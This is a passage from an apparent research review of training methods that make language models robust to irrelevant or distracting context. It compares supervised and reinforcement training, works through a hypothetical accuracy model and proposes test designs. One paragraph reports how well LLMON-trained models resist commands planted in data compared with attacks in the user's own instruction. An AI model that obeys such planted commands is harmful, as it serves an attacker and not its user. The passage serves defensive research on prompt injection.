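| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Inserted tasks | Other reasoning models, after strict filtering | Reasoning models |
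| Shbita and colleagues | Instructions and blocks of data | Existing instruction-tuning data | Base models |

The starting model explains part of the pattern. A reasoning model has already had extensive training in solving problems step by step, and training it on answers in another style can disrupt that skill, which is less developed in a base model. But the starting model cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the studies trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B and versions of Qwen3-4B, and supervised training harmed Qwen3-4B in one and helped it greatly in the other.

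The use of outside answers does not by itself explain why supervised training failed, because the successful study of inserted tasks also trained on other models' answers. Those answers came from reasoning models and had passed a strict filter for correctness and relevance, so they may have disrupted the trained models' own style of reasoning less. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem more directly, because the model learns from responses it wrote itself. This may be why it improved Qwen3-4B when supervised training on the same dataset did not.

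The amount of harm the distractors did before training probably matters a great deal. As a rough approximation,

accuracy = share of problems the model can solve × share of prompts on which it is not diverted

Suppose supervised training lowers the share of problems a model can solve from 80% to 65% but makes the model harder to distract. The hypothetical figures below show the results with two kinds of distractor.

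| Distractor | Prompts on which it diverts the model, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted task | 85% → 5% | 12% → 62% |
| Random document | 10% → 2% | 72% → 64% |

Scores rose 50 points in one test and fell 8 in the other, with the same loss of ability in both cases. Inserted tasks had lowered Qwen3-4B's score to 13.7%, so the score could rise a lot even if training caused some forgetting. After supervised training it scored 60.7%, still about 20 points below its score without distractors before training. That gap could come from remaining distraction, lost ability or both.

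The NoisyInstruct results only partly fit this explanation. Qwen3-4B's relative loss from supervised training was smallest with hard distractors, which had harmed it most, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B's gain also came with hard distractors. Qwen3-30B-A3B did not follow this pattern, since its loss was slightly larger with hard distractors than with random ones.

How easily a model can recognise the distractors also matters. An inserted task contains a command, and LLMON marks the relevant text with an identifier. A hard document has neither feature, so the model has to compare its content with the question. Simple supervised examples may be enough to teach a model to use a visible cue, but not to make this comparison.

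Finally, the tests differed in how closely they resembled the training data. Yoran and colleagues tested their models mainly on new questions from the datasets they had trained on, a focus they describe as "in-domain". RAFT is also meant for a known collection of documents. NoisyInstruct covers many subjects but was designed to exclude the questions in NoisyBench, so models trained on it had to apply what they had learned to 11 other datasets. A company that trains a model for one document collection may therefore succeed with supervised examples that would damage a general-purpose model. Yandex avoided a separate stage of narrow training by including the irrelevant documents in pretraining, and this mixture cut its model's loss from 30–40% to 10%.

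### What a fair test needs

A model that scores well on the distractors used in training may have learned either to judge relevance or to use a shortcut. Three more kinds of test prompt would help show which it learned.

| Test prompt | Example | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of distractor | A solved arithmetic problem before the Titanic question, after training only on documents | The model recognises only familiar distractors |
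| No distractor | The Titanic question alone | Training has damaged other abilities |
| Useful context that contradicts stored knowledge | A story in which the Titanic sinks in 1915, with a question about the story | The model ignores useful context |

Test questions where the context conflicts with the model's stored knowledge are especially important. A model that always answers "1912" would pass a test with distractors about the Britannic but fail the question about the story. A model that relies on stored knowledge in this way would also ignore a user's new price list or corrected address. Ordinary questions with helpful passages are a weaker check, because the model may be able to answer them without using the passages.

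None of the four studies covers all of this. Lee and colleagues tested on documents and chats from sources absent from the training set, but the categories of distractor were the same. Shbita and colleagues measured ordinary abilities and had a security team try attacks from outside the training data. The LLMON models resisted about 80% to 85% of commands planted in data but only 33% to 37% of attacks in the user's own instruction, where the notation no longer separates trusted from untrusted text.

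A fair comparison also needs a model trained on the same questions and answers without distractors. Otherwise, the score combines the effects of practice on the task, a change in answer style and resistance to noise. Yoran and colleagues included this control, so their modest gains are easier to interpret than some of the larger ones reported since.

The distractors in all four studies were documents, chats, instructions or data, not demonstrations. The random chats in NoisyInstruct come closest to demonstrations, since they contain requests followed by replies, but they are not worked examples of the user's task. Malu and colleagues varied the demonstrations in their training prompts, but every one was correct and belonged to the task.

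Results with documents may not carry over to demonstrations. A developer can label a passage as useful by checking whether it helps to answer the question, but the usefulness of a demonstration also depends on the other demonstrations in the prompt. The same correct example could be useful in one training prompt and a distractor in another.
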